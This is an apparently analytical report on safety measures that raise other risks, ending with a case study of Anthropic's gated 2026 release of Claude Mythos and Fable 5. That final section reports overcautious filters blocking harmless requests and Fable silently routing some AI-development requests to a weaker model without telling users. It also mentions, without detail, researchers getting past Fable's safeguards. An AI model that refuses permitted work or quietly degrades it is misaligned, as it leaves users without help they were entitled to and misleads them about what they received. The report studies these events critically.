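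Hospital medicine offers something closer to a base rate, because the Harvard Medical Practice Study drew a representative sample of patients' records instead of starting from memorable failures. According to Wiener, it found that care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Applied to the whole United States, those rates imply more than 150,000 deaths a year, well above the toll from road and workplace accidents combined. The study counted only harm, so hospitals may still save far more people than they kill, and the rate at which treatment does more harm than good could be much lower than 3.7%. Wiener is almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation had likewise helped more than it hurt, though he admits that this is hard to test.

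*Do Federal Regulations Reduce Mortality* (Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi, 2000) compared the harms and benefits of 24 American federal rules on health, safety and the environment. It found that most of the rules probably increased the risk of death, but that the 24 together reduced it, because a few of them saved so many lives. For example, if twenty rules each caused ten deaths a year and the other four each prevented a thousand, five out of six rules would backfire, but the whole set would still save 3,800 lives a year. The share of measures that backfire is therefore a poor guide to whether a programme of regulation makes people safer.

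### How compliance costs become deaths

Much of the harm in that tally is deaths that nobody can trace to a particular rule. Companies pass on the cost of complying with a regulation through higher prices, lower wages or lower profits. People then have less money for medical care, safer cars and better food, and a few of them die earlier. Economists use the term "cost-per-life-saved cutoff" for the amount of lost income that leads to one extra death. A rule that costs more than the cutoff for each life it saves will cause more deaths than it prevents.

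There are two ways to estimate the cutoff. The direct method compares the death rates of people with different incomes. The indirect method, which Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, set out, uses a formula:

cutoff = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Suppose these people spend ten cents of every extra dollar on their health. A rule that costs them $100 million then cuts their health spending by $10 million, which would have prevented one death, so the cutoff is $100 million.

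Estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Ralph Keeney produced an influential early one in 1990. *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999) reached nearly the same figure by studying how income affects risky habits. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) reviewed the direct estimates and added an indirect one. *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50States*, a summary from ASAHP, an association of schools for health professions, gives a figure from a 2022 study.

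| Estimate | Lost income that leads to one extra death |
|---|---|
| Keeney, converted to 1999 prices | $14.7 million |
| Viscusi | $30–70 million |
| Lutter and colleagues | $15 million |
| Direct studies reviewed by Broughel and Viscusi | $8–26 million |
| Broughel and Viscusi's own indirect estimate | $75–123 million |
| The 2022 study that ASAHP summarises | $38.6 million |

If every $15 million of spending causes one death, a rule that costs $50 million per life saved causes more than three deaths for each life it saves. If the cutoff is $100 million instead, the same rule causes half a death per life saved and reduces deaths on balance. Lutter and Viscusi, who wrote the tally of 24 rules with a third author, had published the $15 million figure a year earlier. Viscusi later concluded with Broughel that the direct estimates were probably too low and that about $100 million was a reasonable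 rule of thumb. They also compared their cutoff with the average estimates of cost per life saved for nine recent air pollution rules and found that these rules reduced deaths on balance, although they thought the official benefits might be too optimistic. Fewer rules would count as backfiring under the $100 million cutoff than under the $15 million one.

The method caused a political row when the White House budget office tried it in 1992. The office held up a workplace rule on air contaminants, arguing that the cost would make workers poorer and therefore less healthy. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". Congress's auditors, then named the General Accounting Office, objected that the correlation between wealth and health did not prove that money makes people healthier. Illness also makes people poor, and if that explained the whole correlation, the cost of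 a rule would not cause any deaths.

Studies of people whose income changed for reasons unrelated to their health give mixed results. Broughel and Viscusi cite a study of Swedish lottery players in which winning reduced the chance of dying, and a later one that found no effect on adult mortality. In American counties where Native American tribes opened casinos, mortality had fallen by 2% four or more years afterwards. But when a change in the law gave some American pensioners larger payments than others born slightly later, those with the larger payments died at a higher rate. Broughel and Viscusi reply that studies that find no effect usually cover short periods or only adults, whereas poverty may do the most harm in childhood.

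Even if lost income does kill, the method may exaggerate how much income people lose. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, a 2002 law review article by Rascoff and Revesz, points out that one company's compliance cost is another company's revenue. By the same reasoning, unemployed people who get jobs cleaning up toxic waste should become healthier. The effect also depends on who pays. A $6 million bill would not shorten Bill Gates's life, but it might shorten lives in a poor town. A government could address this by dividing the cost differently instead of weakening the rule.

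Wiener treats deaths caused by the expense of a safety measure as a loss of resources, not as a countervailing risk, while Rascoff and Revesz see no sharp line between the two. The distinction makes sense when judging whether a measure has raised another danger. An AI law that cost billions of dollars might shorten some lives by making people poorer, but those deaths would not be evidence that the law had increased misuse or concentrated power.

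Whipple reports a 1979 analysis of West German data, which found that making and installing about $33 million worth of safety equipment caused the equivalent of one death through accidents at work. This estimate doesn't require an assumption about how income affects health, but it is too high if the workers would otherwise have had equally dangerous jobs.

### The benefits that analysts leave out

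Rascoff and Revesz's main complaint is that researchers who study the side effects of regulation look only for harmful ones. They give the example of American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust. Officials wanted cleaner air and expected to save between 212 and 551 lives a year. By 1989, an idling new car gave off less than a sixtieth as much carbon monoxide as a 1967 model. This made it much harder to die by accident from exhaust fumes in a closed garage. Such deaths fell by half between 1970 and 1987, although growth in the population and the number of cars suggested they would double.

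Climate policy has similar side effects. Power stations that burn less coal also release less of the pollution that damages lungs. Rascoff and Revesz cite a study estimating that, under a modest American carbon tax of $25 a tonne, cleaner air would be worth $13 to $14 for each tonne of carbon avoided. An analysis that counted the harm from higher electricity prices but left out the cleaner air would make the tax look much worse than it was.

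Graham and Wiener expected accidental benefits to be rarer than accidental harms. They argued that organised groups press regulators to move risks onto people who have no say in the decision, and that nothing comparable produces accidental benefits. Officials might even reduce a benefit if they would get no political credit for it. Rascoff and Revesz reply that rule-making usually involves groups on opposite sides, and that a group asking for protection gains allies if its proposal also helps other people. They add that Graham and Wiener's argument covers only cases in which a risk moves from one group to another, so it could not explain why a drug should have more bad side effects than good ones.

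They also think that American institutions favour people who complain of harmful side effects. The White House office that reviews regulations has mostly tried to restrain regulation. In court, a company that wants to delay a rule gains time by raising a harm that officials overlooked, but a supporter of the rule who sues over an overlooked benefit may delay the protection they want.

One such lawsuit shows that a real side effect can be small. Ozone near the ground damages lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light. In 1999 a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider whether a stricter ozone limit would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The agency concluded in 2001 that this harm was negligible compared with the benefit to people's lungs, but it was defending its own rule. Randall Lutter, whose research the companies had used in the case, replied with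 a co-author that the agency had given the evidence too little weight.

Rascoff and Revesz show that helpful side effects exist and that the literature had neglected them, but their examples are also hand-picked, so they don't establish that such effects are as common as harmful ones. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, Heinzerling makes a related criticism of a well-known comparison of life-saving measures by Tammy Tengs and John Graham. The comparison counted only lives saved, which left out many of the benefits of environmental rules. Heinzerling also objects to readers who took the comparison as proof that regulation commits "statistical murder".

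### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

The best-known test of risk compensation concerns cars. From 1966 the US government required manufacturers to fit safety features such as seat belts and padded dashboards. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern of road deaths from earlier years to predict how many there would have been without the rules, and compared this with the actual number. He concluded that the rules had made driving safer for drivers, but that more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents had cancelled almost the entire gain. He thought drivers had taken more risks because they were better protected.

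Peltzman's result depends on his prediction of what road deaths would have been without the rules. The late 1960s differed from earlier years in many ways, including the number of young drivers, and any change his equations missed would look like an effect of the rules. In 1985, Whipple already described the finding as disputed.

Seat belt laws allowed a better test, because American states passed them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared the states between 1983 and 1997. If belts made people drive more carelessly, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen as more drivers wore them. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. Wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by clearly less than the government had assumed. The study is strong evidence against the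 claim that risk compensation cancels the benefit, but it does not rule out a small change in driving, and it did not test the other safety features that Peltzman studied.

In the 1980s Viscusi found that child-resistant caps on medicine bottles had not reduced poisonings, apparently because some parents left the caps off or became careless with other medicines. But in 1996 Gregory Rodgers of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the packaging rules, estimated that the caps had cut child deaths from prescription drugs by 45%, preventing about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. His employer had an interest in the answer, but he had nearly two decades of data on deaths, which matter more than minor poisonings.

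Drivers who take more risks when they wear seat belts are not necessarily worse off. Rascoff and Revesz imagine someone who drives at 60 miles an hour without a belt and at 65 with one. The driver gives up some safety to save time, which is reasonable unless the extra speed endangers other people, such as pedestrians or other drivers.

Fuel-economy standards encouraged manufacturers to sell lighter cars, which protect their occupants less in a crash. In 1989 Robert Crandall and John Graham estimated that the American standards caused thousands of deaths a year. An appeals court cited their study in 1992 when it ruled that regulators had not dealt with the problem properly, and for almost thirty years the estimate was a standard example of a rule that causes deaths. But a lighter car also does less damage to whatever it hits. In 2017 Antonio Bento, Kenneth Gillingham and Kevin Roth took this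 into account in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion and Accident Fatalities* and found that the standards had reduced deaths on balance.

Airbags killed some people, most of them children in the passenger seat, and investigators could examine each crash. By Wiener's figures, driver's-side airbags killed 19 people and saved 1,500. Deaths caused by airbags were about 1% of the number of lives saved in the driver's seat and 20% in the passenger's.

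### Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Fearing another accident, Japan shut down all its other reactors over the following months, and Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. The closures made both countries rely more on other fuels.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, examines the effects of Japan's switch from nuclear power to imported fossil fuels after the Fukushima disaster. The imported fuels raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of price from other changes after the disaster. People used less electricity where it cost more, and more of them died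 in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities studied, which contain a little over a quarter of Japan's population.

The study compared the deaths from cold with 1,232 deaths that others had attributed to the accident, almost all from the evacuation rather than radiation. This comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other plants could not undo the accident. The deaths from cold have to be weighed against the accidents that the shutdown prevented. If another accident would have killed as many people as Fukushima did, the shutdown would have had to prevent about one accident in four years to save as many lives as were lost to the cold. If the worst case would have killed 50,000, preventing a 2.6% chance of it would have been enough. Someone who fears a much worse accident than Fukushima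 can therefore accept the study and still defend a temporary closure, particularly for the months when engineers were checking whether other plants had the same weakness.

Germany's reactor closures mainly raised the risk from air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, also from 2019, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power station records and a machine-learning model to predict how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power, and that the extra pollution was killing more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. In the version published in a journal in 2022, they lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from deaths caused by pollution.

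The closures could have saved lives on balance only if the eight reactors had been very dangerous. Even if a major accident would kill 100,000 people, many more than most estimates for Chernobyl, the chance of one at the eight reactors would have to be above 1.1% a year to outweigh 1,100 deaths a year from pollution. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, which suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year for eight reactors. The closures therefore probably increased total harm, though much of that harm came from the choice of replacement. Germany could have reduced both risks by closing coal plants first and reactors later.

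### Privacy rules and the largest vendors

Market share is the nearest equivalent to a death count for measuring whether a rule concentrates power. The European Union began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, published in 2023 by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

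One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. As the law intended, fewer companies were handling people's data. But websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, which gives large companies more weight. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing shares of those owned by Google and Facebook.

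By the end of 2018, the overall increase in market concentration had disappeared. It lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Measuring only the first week would have shown a clear tradeoff between privacy and competition, and measuring only December might have missed it. Its persistence in advertising suggests that a well-enforced rule may concentrate a market more than one that companies expect to ignore. Johnson and colleagues had no control group of identical websites outside the law's reach, but the sudden change in the week of enforcement makes other explanations unlikely.

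The law seems to have affected new products for longer. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and some may have been the ones that treated people's data worst, which would make their removal a success for the law. The rest of the loss was of possible competitors, which market shares don't capture because they exclude products that were never launched.

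A more concentrated market for advertising tools is also much less serious than control of a society. Google could raise its prices, but its lead in web analytics did not give it the power to arrest people. Politics provides better evidence about the stronger kind of power concentration.

### Emergency powers and the decline of democracies

A state of emergency lets a government bypass some of the usual limits on its power so that it can deal with a war, an uprising or a disaster. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while it was under a state of emergency. For example, if 4% of democracies would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, 7% would under a state of emergency.

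This association could arise in three ways. A government might be tempted to use emergency powers to weaken its courts or opponents. The crisis that led to the emergency might do the damage itself, since civil wars and economic collapse undermine democracies with or without a declared emergency. Or a leader who already planned to dismantle democracy might declare an emergency as the first step. Refusing the powers would have saved the democracy only in the first case, although it might have slowed the leader in the third. Lührmann and Rooney statistically controlled for differences between countries, but no control can fully capture how severe a crisis is or what a leader privately intends.

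The Covid-19 pandemic came close to allowing a better comparison, because countries faced the same crisis and responded differently. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a 2021 study by Lührmann, Amanda Edgell and others, recorded how 144 countries treated democratic standards during the pandemic. Some governments censored the press, sidelined their parliaments or imposed emergency measures without a time limit, while others did not. These violations had no clear link to lower death rates. Some countries counted Covid deaths less honestly than others, and those that censored journalists were probably the least reliable, but underreporting would, if anything, have made the violators look more successful. The finding suggests that governments could have avoided much of the loss of freedom without giving up protection from the virus.

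### Security programmes that create new dangers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began screening all checked baggage at airports. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon separated the effect of the screening from the general fear of flying by comparing airports that introduced it at different times. The screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. Some people drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile, and the researchers estimated that this caused 129 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002. At that rate, over a year, the screening would have had to prevent the loss of two airliners with about 250 people each to save as many lives as were lost on the roads, but nobody knows how many attacks it deterred.

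A week after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US government responded by funding much more research into dangerous germs, and universities, companies and public agencies built laboratories to do it. According to *High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, the number of laboratories that worked at the second-highest level of biological containment and were registered to handle the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

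The auditors found that no single federal agency was responsible for overseeing all the country's high-containment laboratories, or knew how many there were. Different agencies had paid for their own laboratories without anyone working out how many the country needed. Each laboratory carries some risk of an accident or a deliberate release, so the auditors concluded that the national risk grows with the number of laboratories. They had no estimate of how much it had grown.

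In 2008 the FBI announced that the 2001 anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine scientist at the Army's biodefence institute. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. But if the FBI was right, both the anthrax and the expertise to use it came from a programme meant to protect the country. The government responded to the attacks by giving thousands more people similar access to dangerous pathogens.

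Accidents have followed, though none has started an epidemic. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for over a decade because its staff thought it was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it, directly or through others, and nobody fell ill. The research has also produced vaccines and treatments that might save many lives in an attack. Because there has been no large attack or large accident since 2001, we can't tell from the record whether the risk of an attack or the risk of an accident changed more.

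### The cases side by side

The table includes one measure that also lowered a second risk, because listing only harmful side effects would repeat the bias that Rascoff and Revesz describe.

| Measure | Target risk | Other risk affected | Size of the effect | Did total harm rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release controls at French reactors | Radiation reaching the public | Radiation reaching workers | Workers' dose exceeded the public's gain in 8 of 9 systems | Total dose rose in those 8 |
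| Seat belt laws | Deaths in cars | Careless driving | No significant effect | No |
| Driver-side airbags | Deaths in crashes | Deaths caused by airbags | 19 killed, 1,500 saved | No |
| Fuel-economy standards | Fuel use | Deaths in crashes | Thousands a year in an early study, a net reduction in a later one | Probably not |
| Carbon monoxide limits | Air pollution | Accidental poisoning by exhaust | Fell by half when experts expected it to double | No, both risks fell |
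| Japan's nuclear shutdown | Another nuclear accident | Deaths in cold weather | At least 1,280 in four years | Yes, unless a very deadly accident was likely |
| Germany's nuclear closures | A nuclear accident | Air pollution | More than 1,100 deaths a year | Probably |
| Baggage screening | Attacks on aircraft | Deaths on the roads | 129 in three months | Unknown |
| EU privacy law | Abuse of personal data | Market concentration | Up 17%, mostly gone within months | No common measure |
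| States of emergency | War, unrest or disaster | Decline of democracy | 75% more likely, cause uncertain | Unknown |
| US biodefence laboratories | Biological attack | Accidents and misuse by staff | Registered laboratories more than tripled | Unknown |

Counting the rows in this table does not give the base rate at which safety measures backfire, because researchers study the measures that look most likely to have backfired, and writers repeat the most surprising results. If 20 out of 1,000 safety measures backfired, and a book described all 20 along with 10 successes, two-thirds of the book's cases would be failures, although the true rate would be 2%. The table could also understate the rate, because researchers may never study side effects that are slow or spread thinly over many people.

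Some famous examples are also still cited after the evidence for them has weakened. Writers on risk tradeoffs often mention that the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate, which pushed people towards saccharin, another suspected carcinogen. Rascoff and Revesz repeated this example in 2002, two years after the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens because the way it caused tumours in rats does not apply to people. Wiener warned that some of the examples in his own list were probably exaggerated, and that each needed careful study.

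The cases with the best data resemble AI the least. Millions of people use seat belts, airbags and medicine bottles, each accident harms only a few of them, and regulators can fix a bad design after counting the first deaths, as they did with airbags. These cases are a reason not to assume that safety measures make people careless enough to cancel the benefit, but they offer little guidance about a danger that might appear only once. The nuclear closures are somewhat closer to AI, because governments were trying to prevent a rare disaster and accepted a steady, less visible harm in exchange, but doctors and statisticians could still count that harm within a few years.

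The privacy law, the states of emergency and the biodefence laboratories most resemble the tradeoffs that worry people about AI, because in each case a response to one danger may have given a particular group more power or more dangerous knowledge. Researchers also know least about whether these three measures made people safer. The biodefence programme is perhaps the most instructive, since it gave more approved experts access to dangerous materials, and the FBI believes the original attacker was an approved expert. A gated release of an AI model also relies on approving the people who get access.

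## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find security flaws in software, and write code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before criminals had a model as capable. Restricting access was meant to limit misuse, but it required someone to choose who got the model. Anthropic made that choice alone at first, but by mid-June the US government had shown that it could overrule the company.

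### From a gated release to an export ban

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who could use the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands the programme | About 200 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone for Fable 5, a few approved partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both | No customers |
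| 26 June | The government approves limited use of Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after the government lifts its order | Everyone for Fable 5, some US organisations for Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Anthropic merges its access programmes | Security professionals who qualify, for Mythos 5.1 |

The eleven outside partners at the launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which shares its name with the programme. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to release equally capable models widely once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous answers. Within ten days, OpenAI announced that it too would withhold a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public.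 It later gave vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to need special handling. A developer could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could choose those partners together with officials. Taking part was voluntary, and the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

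Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out a week later. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. When a Fable user asked for something that looked risky, such as help with hacking or dangerous biology, filters diverted the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic executive acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first.

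On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and that the government had learned of their report.

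By the time the government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic had built a new filter for the weakness Amazon found. It also committed to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, alert them quickly to serious misuse, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these commitments as the Commerce Department's condition for dropping its licence requirement.

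In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with a separate programme for verified security professionals. Applicants could seek one of three levels of access, each with fewer filters than the public got. The original partners moved to a level called Specialized Access. The new rules also covered any models Anthropic released later.

### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

The restriction could lower the risk of misuse only if defenders used the time to repair their software. In an update of 22 May, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Repairs like these protect everyone who uses the software. But the update does not report how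 many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, which is the most important figure.

Anyone can check the figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first totals for reports and repairs, and the November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

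| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted far fewer repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports his count as 217 flaws fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found both numbers correct. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic.

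The ledger and the dashboard show very different rates of repair. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 repairs that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even at the dashboard's rate, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reported flaws that remained open, and Anthropic's models had found almost 12,000 new candidates during those two months.

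The backlog is less serious than it looks because many of the reports don't describe dangerous flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. He analysed 34 and judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

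False alarms also take up maintainers' time, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that by October the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Using AI to write the repairs does not yet solve the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious flaws, using the versions that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to vetted defenders. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before. Neither model was Mythos, which might do better.

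One comparison suggests that lack of access to the strongest model was not the main obstacle to repairs. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers fixed less than a third as many in the whole period up to November. Anthropic says this is because the businesses were repairing their own code, whereas the open-source fixes depended on volunteers and a formal reporting process.

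Cornelißen points out that none of these figures covers what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Those repairs were the main purpose of the gated release, so the public record may miss most of its benefit. The public therefore has to rely on Anthropic and its partners for evidence that the benefit was large. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it a big problem that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic waits because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but the delay also makes its claims harder to check.

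### Attacks and the length of the head start

VulnCheck had also identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws found by Anthropic by November, and attackers had used only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the useful flaws in time. It leaves out attacks through flaws that other people found with other tools, and no count can include the attacks that criminals would have made if they had been able to use Mythos.

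A restriction stops reducing misuse once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. They may already have had an equivalent model for finding software flaws. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, though a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists. In June, Schneier said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. There is stronger evidence that Mythos was better at writing working attacks. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks.

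This difference favours the restriction. Defenders mainly need to find flaws to fix them, whereas attackers also have to exploit them. If public models were nearly as good as Mythos at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, withholding Mythos hampered attackers more than the defenders who were denied access. Those defenders still lost something, because they sometimes need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

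Nobody has established how long the lead lasted. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The researcher Nathan Lambert has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 9 months. Counted from April, that lag would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027.

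The strictest stage of the restriction lasted only nine weeks, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5. The software industry normally waits 90 days after discovering a flaw before making it public, so this stage was shorter than one ordinary repair period. However, Fable's safeguards continued to block the most dangerous abilities, which extended defenders' head start over anyone who couldn't get around them.

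The government's order is harder to justify as a way of reducing misuse. Anthropic tested the abilities described in Amazon's report and concluded that several weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the report's one working attack. If so, withdrawing Fable for 19 days took little capability away from attackers, while defenders lost access to Mythos 5. The new filter is a modest lasting gain because it blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. These findings are Anthropic's assessment of its own product, although it says government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

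The April restriction likely lowered the risk of misuse somewhat, mostly because large software companies made repairs and because it delayed access to automated attacks. The June order probably did little to lower the risk further.

### Who gained control

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an early response published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, and David Lie objected that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding by itself which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power station, people who had no part in the decision would suffer. They thought it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software. But they suspected that Mythos would be weakest on unusual systems, such as medical devices and industrial controls, where an attacker with specialist knowledge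 could make up for its weakness. They wanted academics and specialists to have access too, because fifty companies could not supply all the expertise needed to protect such systems.

Anthropic's expansion in June partly met this criticism by bringing in organisations from power, water and healthcare, but the company still chose who got access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations had lobbied it privately for two months to be let in. Axios argues that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Some of the first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a head start could help them win customers from smaller rivals.

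Whether it did is unknown. Axios treats it as something to watch for, and to measure it, researchers would have to track the sales or products of security firms with and without access, much as they tracked website vendors after Europe's privacy law. The public release of Fable did little for small security firms because Fable's filters blocked the work those firms needed to do. The October programme was more useful to them because they could apply for the stronger models.

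A separate restriction affected Anthropic's own competitors more directly. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 switched some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. Users discovered the switch because Anthropic had described it in the model's safety documentation. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days. Secretly giving rivals worse help is a clearer case of a developer using a safeguard to strengthen its own position, even if unintentionally, than choosing which banks and browser makers to protect first. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule: the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could.

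*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes the broadest case against the restrictions. It argues that they give a few companies and agencies more control over AI while diverting money and attention from resilience, and it notes that the administration proposed cutting the main civilian cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027. That cut would weaken defences, but the restrictions did not cause it. As written, the policy combined restriction with resilience. The June executive order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

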